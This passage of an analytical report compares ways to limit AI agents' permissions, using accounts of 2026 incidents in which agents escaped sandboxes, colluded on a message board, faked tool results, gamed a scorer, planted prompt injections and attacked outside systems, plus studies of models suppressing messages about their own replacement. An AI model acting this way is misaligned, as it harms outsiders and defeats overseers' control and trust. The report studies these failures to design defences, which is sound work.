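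Provenance could still have limited the harm if the host had checked where the *target* came from. The Institute never named the developer, whom Mythos 5 found by searching. A CaMeL-style policy that allowed attacks only on addresses in the operator's instructions would have blocked any attack on the developer. It would also have blocked the intended solution in the runs where the instructions wrongly put the necessary network off limits. The much stricter trusted-action rule in Fides would have blocked consequential actions as soon as the agent read anything from the range, ending most runs almost immediately.

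For the developer under attack, the source of inputs was the right basis for permissions. Mythos 5 planted instructions for the developer's coding assistant, which is ordinary prompt injection. An assistant that loses some permissions when it reads a stranger's text would have been much safer to use on that project.

The evidence about disposition was mixed but reassuring overall. Before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of all other earlier Claude models and other developers' models. Mythos 5 also had the best score yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, but that score had no bearing on the Institute's test, which involved no injection. Someone who ranked the seven models by this evidence would have had little reason to single out Mythos 5 for tighter limits. In the same assessment, Anthropic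 did report that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that it showed internal signs of knowing that these were transgressions. That describes the behaviour in July well, but it didn't indicate how often such actions would happen or how severe they would be.

Three days before the first unsanctioned action, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in another of the Institute's studies had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The finding was a reason to limit every model, but it didn't help to choose between them. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

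Comparing the agents' permissions with their task would have shown the problem most clearly. The agents needed the internet to download tools, but the connection also let them open accounts, send messages and submit code to strangers' projects. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so closing the connection would have prevented them all, including Sol's two. Allowing only downloads from approved sites would probably have prevented nearly all of them while still letting the agents get their tools. Excluding Mythos 5 would have prevented 17, but someone would have had to know beforehand to exclude it.

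The Institute allowed internet access to make the test realistic, since a test without it may underestimate what a real attacker could do with the model. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also doubted whether models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. It therefore granted too much access partly because of an untested assumption about the models' disposition.

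AISI now requires a specific reason each time it grants internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) adopts the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

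## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: solvable and unsolvable tasks

AISI's incident allows a comparison of seven models on much the same task. OpenAI's incident earlier that month allows a comparison of tasks, because two models did most of the damage while working through 898 different tasks with similar permissions.

The tasks came from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real software flaws. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack on a practice copy, then retrieve a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the benchmark with its cyber safeguards off and meant every agent to work alone, without internet access.

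From 8 July, agents left each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

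In the Anthropic and AISI incidents, the agents had open internet access. OpenAI had withheld this from its agents, so their permissions roughly matched their task, but the agents overcame the controls that enforced those permissions.

### Forty-seven to one

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives the ratio per task:

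| Tasks | Number | Share of tasks discussed | Share per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 93% | 0.47% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 7% | 0.01% |

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 16 of the 700 solved tasks.

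The ratio covers requests for help, a step towards harm that breaks the rules of the test but doesn't yet damage anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports how many of those 700 had unsolved tasks, so the ratio can't be applied to the attack itself.

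Most agents with unsolved tasks probably never used the board. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 board users were among those 4,400, they would be only 27% of them.

### Impossible, difficult or just long

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Wang and colleagues mostly gave agents two hours per task in their tests. The best model solved 157 tasks, and agents solved 239 across all runs. Later models with more time solved many more.

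Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can crash the program but can't be used to take it over. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration. That leaves roughly 270 to 360 impossible ones, more than OpenAI's 198. OpenAI's figure is probably lower because its scorer accepted any correct flag, even if the agent had used a different flaw from the one assigned. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120.

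OpenAI also gave the agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its public products allow, and found that those with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. This makes the 47 harder to interpret, because an agent stops when it solves its task but may continue until its budget runs out if it can't.

Run length alone could account for the whole ratio. When GPT-5.5 succeeded in the tests by Wang and colleagues, it took about 50 minutes on average. If an agent has the same small chance of finding the board in every hour it runs, one stuck on an unsolved task for 39 hours would be about 47 times as likely to find it as one that finished in 50 minutes. METR says that many of the July agents ran for several days. Separating the two effects would require comparing agents on solved and unsolved tasks after the same number of hours.

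The agents' own reasoning suggests that impossibility did matter. The agent that started the main board had first concluded that its assigned flaw couldn't yield the flag, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### What METR found about causes

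METR and OpenAI agree that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, but they describe the purpose of the attack differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a primary reason for the attack was to look up solutions online. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

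METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classified about 60 as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by finding solutions or records of other agents' work. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI also describes the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, so its account differs from METR's mostly in emphasis.

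The instructions may have contributed to this preoccupation with scoring. The benchmark's standard prompt limits agents to the assigned flaw, but it states this limit as a condition the final attack must meet to pass. Many agents then looked for ways to appear to have met it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the agent had successfully faked the result of at least one tool call, though only in small tests. The scope statements that helped in the study by Yang and colleagues instead specified which files agents were allowed to touch.

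Agents on the board strongly influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One agent paused because its user hadn't asked it to harm outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The source of an agent's inputs is relevant here, even though no outsider had sent a hostile instruction. The other agents had no authority to assign work, so their posts were untrusted content. A host that withdrew permissions from any agent that read the board could have slowed the spread of the attack. The host would have had to run somewhere the agents couldn't tamper with, and they had already broken into some of the software around them.

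### The same model in a production set-up

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's Codex product than when it ran with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

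A difference of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that disposition is a fixed trait of a model. It is far larger than the roughly sevenfold gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's incident. If a model hypothetically compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs with the generic prompt, it would do so in less than 0.2% with the production set-up. A company that relied on the 0.2% figure and then replaced the system prompt with a short one of its own could underestimate the rate by a factor of 100.

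Claude Opus 4.7 also behaved differently across settings. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early on ExploitGym because it judged the assigned flaw unusable, and that it spent an average of only 14 minutes per task. In Anthropic's longer exercises, it attacked a real company in four runs.

Disposition may still be a useful idea if it includes how a model responds to its instructions, but a company would then have to measure each model in the set-up it plans to use. Some models might improve a hundredfold with a careful prompt and others hardly at all. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even when told not to. OpenAI's result doesn't show whether the prompt or the harness made the difference, since both changed together.

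A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack like this one, at least one almost certainly will. Reducing the chance to 1 in 100,000 still leaves an 18% probability that at least one does (1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). In July, a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

### Habits learned in training

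The strongest evidence that the model itself mattered is that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran this model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join the attack, because that also depends on how many agents were launched on each. If 95% of all the agents launched ran the research model, the two models were equally likely to join.

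OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs that produced the model, it found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure had increased during part of the run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

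Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the interface did not allow. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI says such probing was especially common when the tools or internet access a task required were missing or broken. Before OpenAI published these findings, Willison (2026) suspected that the training of a new model was key to what went wrong.

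Unsolvable tasks therefore probably both taught the model during training to look for ways around obstacles and gave it a reason to do so in July. Anthropic's experience suggests that training can also have the opposite effect. When it added impossible tasks and rewarded a model for accepting failure, the model's biased reasoning decreased. The evidence about OpenAI's training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation didn't cover it.

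The problem extended beyond the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, running with reduced safeguards, repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the software service.

### What a task type has to include

All 898 tasks were cyber work, so a rule that set permissions by that category would have treated the 198 unsolved tasks the same as the rest. The category is more useful for judging how severe the harm could be, since an agent practising attacks has the skills and tools to do serious damage. A company can better judge how likely the agent is to go out of scope by looking at whether it can complete its task and how long it keeps trying.

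The same pattern appeared in tasks unrelated to security. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent reasoned at length about how to complete the task, then tried to break into the software service to get outside access.

A host can detect some unsolvable tasks before they start by checking whether the files and tools named in them are available. To detect the others, it needs an indirect sign, such as how long the agent has worked without success. The right time limit depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first 30 minutes, so a 30-minute limit would have lost few solutions. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving tasks well after two hours.

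The agent's reasoning can provide another sign. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring works only while models write down what they intend, as the July agents usually did.

Strict permissions can make a task unsolvable. Noyan's recommended classifier withheld a needed permission from 21% of ordinary office tasks, which would leave a persistent agent in much the same position as the one with the Google Drive links. Granting too few permissions is therefore safer if the agent can report that it is blocked and stop without penalty. Anthropic's research model used such an option every time it was offered one.

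## A study of 23 models in 11 settings: what predicts unsanctioned behaviour

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment at UK AISI that gave 23 models opportunities to misbehave in 11 simulated settings. The researchers changed 12 features of each setting independently and collected 628,653 runs. People investigating the July 2026 incidents, by contrast, had to work backwards from accidents in which the model, the task and the prompt often differed together. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so it doesn't cover any of the models involved in those incidents.

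In one setting, the model sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it handles an employee's email and can fail to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips. In a third, it reviews test records from copies of itself and can recommend releasing the copies even though the records show cheating. A language model judged each run against a written description of the unsanctioned behaviour.

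Six of the features are strategic, meaning that they bear on what the model could gain or lose by misbehaving:

| Strategic features | Non-strategic features |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid actions people wouldn't want |
| Whether that goal conflicts with the company's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the company plans to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
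| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | The date |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

If models misbehave in order to protect themselves or their goals, the strategic features should matter most.

### From odds to probability

Järviniemi and colleagues used logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour. If *p* is the probability, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model is:

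log(odds) = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

The number *b* is the starting level for one model in one setting, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Adding *c* to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by e to the power *c*.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* estimates that a goal conflict multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs without a conflict, its odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. A conflict raises them to 0.167, a probability of 0.167/1.167 = 14.3%. The same effect would raise a starting probability of 50% to 60%. A second feature of the same size would raise the first model's probability from 14.3% to 20%, assuming that features don't strengthen or weaken each other. A brief check for such interactions found nothing significant.

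### How the search for bad behaviour can mislead

The models typically never misbehaved in the first versions of the settings, so the researchers revised the settings until the models did. This creates a risk of circular analysis. Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, and stops when the model misbehaves. If the researcher then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the model doesn't care about being replaced, because the wording was tuned to elicit misbehaviour in that exact scenario, and almost any change would make it less effective.

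Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on randomly drawn combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They also registered their questions and methods in advance. These precautions make the comparison between features fairer, but they don't make the settings typical. The draws still favoured conditions in which the researchers expected trouble, with a goal conflict in 75% of runs. The judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of all runs, but that figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

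### What changed the models' behaviour

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the variation that the 12 features explained. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. UK AISI warns that choosing different features might have changed the split, so the effects of individual features are more informative.

The four features with the largest effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions to avoid unwanted actions, and instructions about independence. The operator writes three of these into the system prompt, which fits OpenAI's finding that its models stayed in scope far more often under the Codex prompt and harness. A company can therefore accidentally make its agent less predictable, for example by telling it to solve problems without asking anyone.

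Telling the model that a person would check its work had a small, inconsistent effect on unsanctioned behaviour, and so did signs that misbehaving would achieve nothing. A model that carefully calculated its advantage should respond to both. Järviniemi and colleagues take the second result as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behaviour, but add that these signs were subtler than the goal conflicts, which often filled several paragraphs.

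Strategic features did not clearly matter more or less in more capable models. The effect of a goal conflict seemed to grow with capability, but much of that growth came from the chip-purchase setting. In that setting, the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the employee's email when there was no conflict, but often asked the employee to confirm first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the matter was urgent, though many employers would prefer an assistant that asks. After the researchers dropped this setting and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

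The newest models were also the most likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the transcripts the researchers checked, while most of the older models hardly ever did.

### Variation between models and between settings

The paper doesn't report how much of the variation lies between models and how much between settings, but it does give the counts for all 253 pairs of model and setting. If each pair counts equally, a standard analysis of variance on the 253 rates gives this split:

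| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between settings | 31% |
| Differences between models | 14% |
| Particular combinations of model and setting | 55% |

The last row is the largest because different models misbehave in different settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to send the email about the chips in 59% of runs, but recommended releasing the cheating models in fewer than 1%. Llama 3.3 70B failed to send the email in 0.3% of runs and recommended release in 99.8%. Ranking the two models by overall disposition would do little to predict their behaviour on either task.

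These shares apply only to the models and settings studied, and several of the settings are versions of the same scenario. Some of the differences reflect competence, since many models recommended release without reading all the records. Even so, a company that knew only which model it was using could not have reliably predicted how the model would behave in a given setting.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives more support for disposition as a predictor of behaviour. The researchers pushed models from six families towards or away from traits such as risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Estimates of a trait from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside that benchmark, and including the model's capabilities improved the predictions. But the researchers had induced these traits themselves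 and measured them with easy multiple-choice questions. It is harder to know whether a tendency to break into a stranger's server would carry over from tests to work in the same way.

### Injection rates across models

None of the 12 features involves an attacker. For hostile content, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on 40 tasks, and Dziemian and colleagues also broke down the results of their contest by kind of agent:

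| Study | Attacks that succeeded, by model | By task or kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3.2% to 41.9% | Up to 51.6%, for a technical writing task |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% to 8.5% | 2.5% for coding, 3.1% for operating a screen, 4.8% for other tools |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the 3.2% rate, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a spending limit that cut its runs short. The next lowest rate was 8.4%. The two studies' rates aren't comparable because one used a fixed set of attacks and the other counted every attempt by human contestants.

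In the contest, the weakest model was 17 times as vulnerable as the strongest, while the kind of agent made only a twofold difference. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more for resisting injection than it did for unsanctioned behaviour in UK AISI's settings. The software around the model matters too. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, using the same models, only 22% worked again. Some of that drop is expected, because they repeated only attacks that had already worked, some of them by luck.

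### Real incidents by cause

Rates from tests can't show which cause does the most damage in practice. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a catalogue called ROGUE-AI by searching the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked each report against the most detailed source they could find and kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

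Of these, 72 did harm outside research and testing. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database (23), and taking a drastic step that would normally need someone's approval (21). Goal overreach accounted for ten, and ignoring an explicit rule for seven. By contrast, 76 of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products were prompt injections.

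Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, whose employer sells agent security products, collected 487 records from incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. Their results look quite different:

| | ROGUE-AI | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2025 to October 2026 | 2022 to September 2026 |
| Cases in which a generative AI agent acted and did real harm | 72 | 81 |
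| Of those, cases with no attacker | 62 (86%) | 34 (42%) |

The rules for selecting cases probably explain much of the gap. ROGUE-AI excludes incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, so it can't show how common misuse is, whereas the registry has a category for it. Reports of harm without an attacker also became far more common in 2026, and the registry covers more of the earlier years. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) used another rule. It drew 695 incidents from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and kept only failures that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

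None of these catalogues can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. They also depend on what people choose to publish. A deleted database is likely to make the news, while a successful injection may go unnoticed, and companies fix many flaws before criminals use them, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The cause labels are rough, since a second language model agreed with the first set of labels in only 55 of the 72 cases. But both catalogues suggest that defending only against hostile content would miss much of the harm.

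### Replaying incidents with and without the hazard

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 simulations. Nearly every simulation has a control that removes only the hazard blamed for the harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the simulation, running the project's tests wipes the live data, while in the control the same tests use a temporary database. Software then checks whether the data survived.

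Five recent models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. The choice of simulation explained 75% of the variation in harm, and the choice of model explained 2%. The models were much closer in age than the 23 in UK AISI's study, which may be why they differed less. They differed most on untrusted instructions, which led to harm in 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without an attacker, the models' harm rates ranged only from 20% to 31%.

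The Hugging Face incident left open whether impossible tasks or long runs drove agents to the message board, and one simulation helps answer that. In one part of it, 35 of 70 agents lacked a key they needed to finish their task. Eleven of the 35 asked for it on a shared board, the first about a minute after the run began. Across all the simulation's runs, none of the 233 agents that had their keys opened the board. Long runs can't explain that difference, so an impossible task can be enough to start agents communicating. The simulation didn't go as far as an attack.

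Many of the simulations also included a defence, usually one recommended in the original report or adopted by the company afterwards. Adding up the results for all five models gives:

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after the test was adapted to evade the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, marked text or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
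| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each defence faced different incidents, and some incidents would have done little harm with no defence at all, so these results don't establish that provenance works better than task scope. The simulated user also always approved exactly what the task required. Even so, one of the models finished only 7 of 27 tasks with approvals switched on.

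### What a fair comparison would need

No study yet compares input source, task and disposition on the same outcome, largely because researchers built their tests for different problems. Injection benchmarks usually contain only attacks. Kumar and colleagues found an attacker in all 1,054 cases of one such benchmark. Noyan measured which permissions an agent would hold, but ran no agents. UK AISI's study varied the models and their circumstances, but not their permissions.

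A fair comparison would run the same tasks with each basis for permissions (input source, task and disposition) switched on or off, giving eight combinations. The tasks would have to include hostile content, honest mistakes, impossible assignments and dishonest users, along with many harmless tasks. For disposition, the host would set permissions from a model's score on a separate set of tests, as a company would have to do. Attackers would need time to adapt to each combination.

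Every combination would also need the same measure of harm, preferably one that software can read from the final state of the system, such as money lost or records deleted. The comparison also has to account for useful work. One way is to adjust each combination until it completes the same share of harmless tasks with the same number of approvals, and then compare the harm.

Such a test would show how well each basis predicts harm. To find out how well each limits harm when its prediction is wrong, the researchers would have to introduce errors deliberately. They could label a hostile email as trusted, describe a task too broadly, or give a reckless model a good score, and then measure the damage.

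The rarer the harm, the more runs the study needs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% rate and a 1% rate, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 independent runs per combination, or 18,500 in all. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it requires about 470,000 runs per combination. The runs would also have to cover many settings, because thousands of runs in one setting would mostly show how models behave in that setting.

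Few groups could afford the larger study, so researchers would probably make the tasks harder until agents failed more often, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. They would then have to test every change on all eight combinations. If they tuned the tasks against an agent with only provenance checks, for example, they would end up with tasks that defeat provenance checks, which would make the other two bases look better than they are.

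## Meta's Rule of Two and other ways to combine the three

Developers have to set permissions before any study has compared the three bases on equal terms, and many already use more than one. They can forbid certain combinations of permissions, merge several judgements into one score, or require every check to pass. The choice between these methods matters most when one of the judgements is wrong.

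### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the data out. A single GitHub tool supplied all three, because it could read issues that anyone could file, open private repositories and create public pull requests. An agent can also leak text by loading an image from a web address or by showing its user a link to click. Willison advised users to avoid the combination, because catching 95% of attacks with a filter is still "a failing grade" in security.

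Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, extends this idea beyond data theft. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

A new session begins with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must validate them in another reliable way.

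Property A concerns the source of the agent's inputs, B and C are permissions, and the task largely determines which of the three a developer can give up. The model's disposition affects only how long the rule should last, since Meta proposes using it until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

### An email assistant and a travel assistant

Meta's main example is an assistant that summarises its user's mail and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the theft:

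| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model |
| B | It runs in a test environment without real data | The model may obey but has nothing valuable to send |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The stolen text doesn't leave |

The first version depends on trusted senders keeping control of their accounts and not forwarding a stranger's text. The second would help little with managing a real inbox.

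A travel assistant needs to search the web (A) and know its user's private details (B), so Meta restricts its ability to change things or communicate externally (C). A person confirms every booking and payment. The assistant may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. Otherwise it could leak a passport number by opening an address on an attacker's server that contains the number.

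Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then use internal systems after the host has permanently switched off outside communication. Because the text from the web is still in its context, the host also has to block changes to the internal systems, or a hostile page could still cause damage there.

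The invoice assistant needs all three properties, because it reads a supplier's email, can access a bank account and sends money. The Rule of Two therefore requires a person to approve each payment, and approval fatigue becomes a problem again. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

### Pairs that are already dangerous

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected to that label, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can't write to or communicate with any system that matters to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

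Ayzenberg's answer protects the user better than it protects other people. In UK AISI's July incident, the agents ran in an isolated sandbox with open internet access, which is roughly A and C without B. The rule permits that combination, but Claude Mythos 5 still attacked a stranger's software project.

The other two pairs carry risks too. An agent with B and C can delete the wrong database without reading anything hostile, and most real-world incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue involved no attacker. An agent with A and B can give its user a thief's account number, and the user may then make the payment. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or unnecessary permissions, and that it supplements least privilege.

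### The trust-to-risk score

The Rule of Two treats each property as present or absent. The score that Shi and colleagues proposed is instead a matter of degree:

score = (trust in inputs × trust in intent) / risk

Trust in inputs is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure the source's reliability, the model's confidence, and how consistently the model interprets the same data. Trust in intent is the trustworthiness of the tool multiplied by the safety of what it returns. Risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The host allows the action if the score reaches a threshold, which is 1.2 or 1.5 in the paper's examples.

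In one example, an advertisement contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. Trust in inputs is 0.09, trust in intent is 0.3 and risk is 1, so the score is 0.027. Under the general rule, a score this low should lead to a refusal, but in the example the system asks the user whether to proceed.

Suppose the invoice assistant wants to pay 1,200 euros. It pays without asking if the score is at least 1.2, asks the user between 1.0 and 1.2, and refuses below 1.0. Two engineers could reasonably choose different numbers (all invented):

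| | Trusting engineer | Wary engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the email's source | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model's confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| **Trust in inputs** | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Trust in the payment tool | 1 | 1 |
| Safety of what it returns | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Trust in intent** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Risk** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| Result | Pays | Refuses |

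The trusting engineer knows the supplier's address and expects the bank to recall a mistaken payment. The wary engineer remembers that thieves take over mailboxes and doubts that the money would come back. Either of the wary engineer's changes alone would block the payment, since each gives a score of 0.86.

The result depends on whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that inputs rated 0.9 are sound nine times out of ten. If the trusting engineer's scores were calibrated, the combined trust of 0.77 would mean a 23% chance that something was wrong. If the user lost the whole 1,200 euros whenever something was wrong, the expected loss would be about 277 euros per payment, which no company would accept. So either the scores aren't probabilities, and it is unclear what their product means, or the threshold is far too low.

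*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that nobody can calibrate a score for intent. A system can check afterwards whether a payment stayed within budget, but it can't observe what the user had in mind, and user feedback partly reflects what people will tolerate rather than what they intended. This argument is strongest for vague requests. It is weaker for theft, because a user whose money went to a thief can say with confidence that they didn't intend it.

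Multiplying the two trust scores is also correct only if the inputs and the plan fail independently. Suppose each score is 0.9, but the agent's plan is always sound when its inputs are. The chance that both are sound is then 0.9, not 0.81. Dividing 0.9 by a risk of 0.7 gives 1.29, which is high enough to allow the payment, but the formula gives 1.16, so the host asks the user. The formula is too strict here, but an attacker can make it too lenient with a forged email that raises both scores. If each rises from 0.5 to 0.9, their product more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81.

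The thresholds do impose one firm limit. Combined trust can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 1.2, an action with a risk above 0.83 can never run automatically. This protection depends on someone rating the risk correctly, and the trusting engineer rated a bank payment at only 0.5.

A more recent scheme, described in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), guards against brief rises in a score by moving an agent up a level of authority only after three consecutive readings clearly above its current level. A single sharp drop can restrict the agent. Each company decides which permissions belong to each level.

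### Requiring every check to pass

A stricter method allows an action only if it passes every check. Noyan's three-source grant and Conflux's intersection of permissions both work this way.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared this method, which requires every check to pass, with a weighted score on 174 constructed file changes by a coding agent. Half contained a fault, such as an embedded password or a path leading outside the permitted folder. The score added up three warning signals with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and refused a change when the total reached 0.6, using values from a published example. No single warning, however serious, was enough for a refusal. The score allowed 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked outright, while requiring every check to pass allowed none.

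A much lower threshold made the score match the stricter method in every case. Zabolotnii proved that, for yes-or-no signals, the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because a single warning then triggers a refusal. The danger comes from letting good results offset bad ones, which a carefully set score can avoid. Shi and colleagues use a product, which is stricter than a sum because a zero for any trust factor makes the whole score zero. A poor factor above zero can still pass if the risk rating is low.

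Neither method catches a fault that no check can detect. When a model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, both methods missed the same 35 of 79 faults. After Zabolotnii set aside errors in the test and faults that the checks weren't designed to catch, the count was 16 missed faults out of 62.

### How refusals and failures add up

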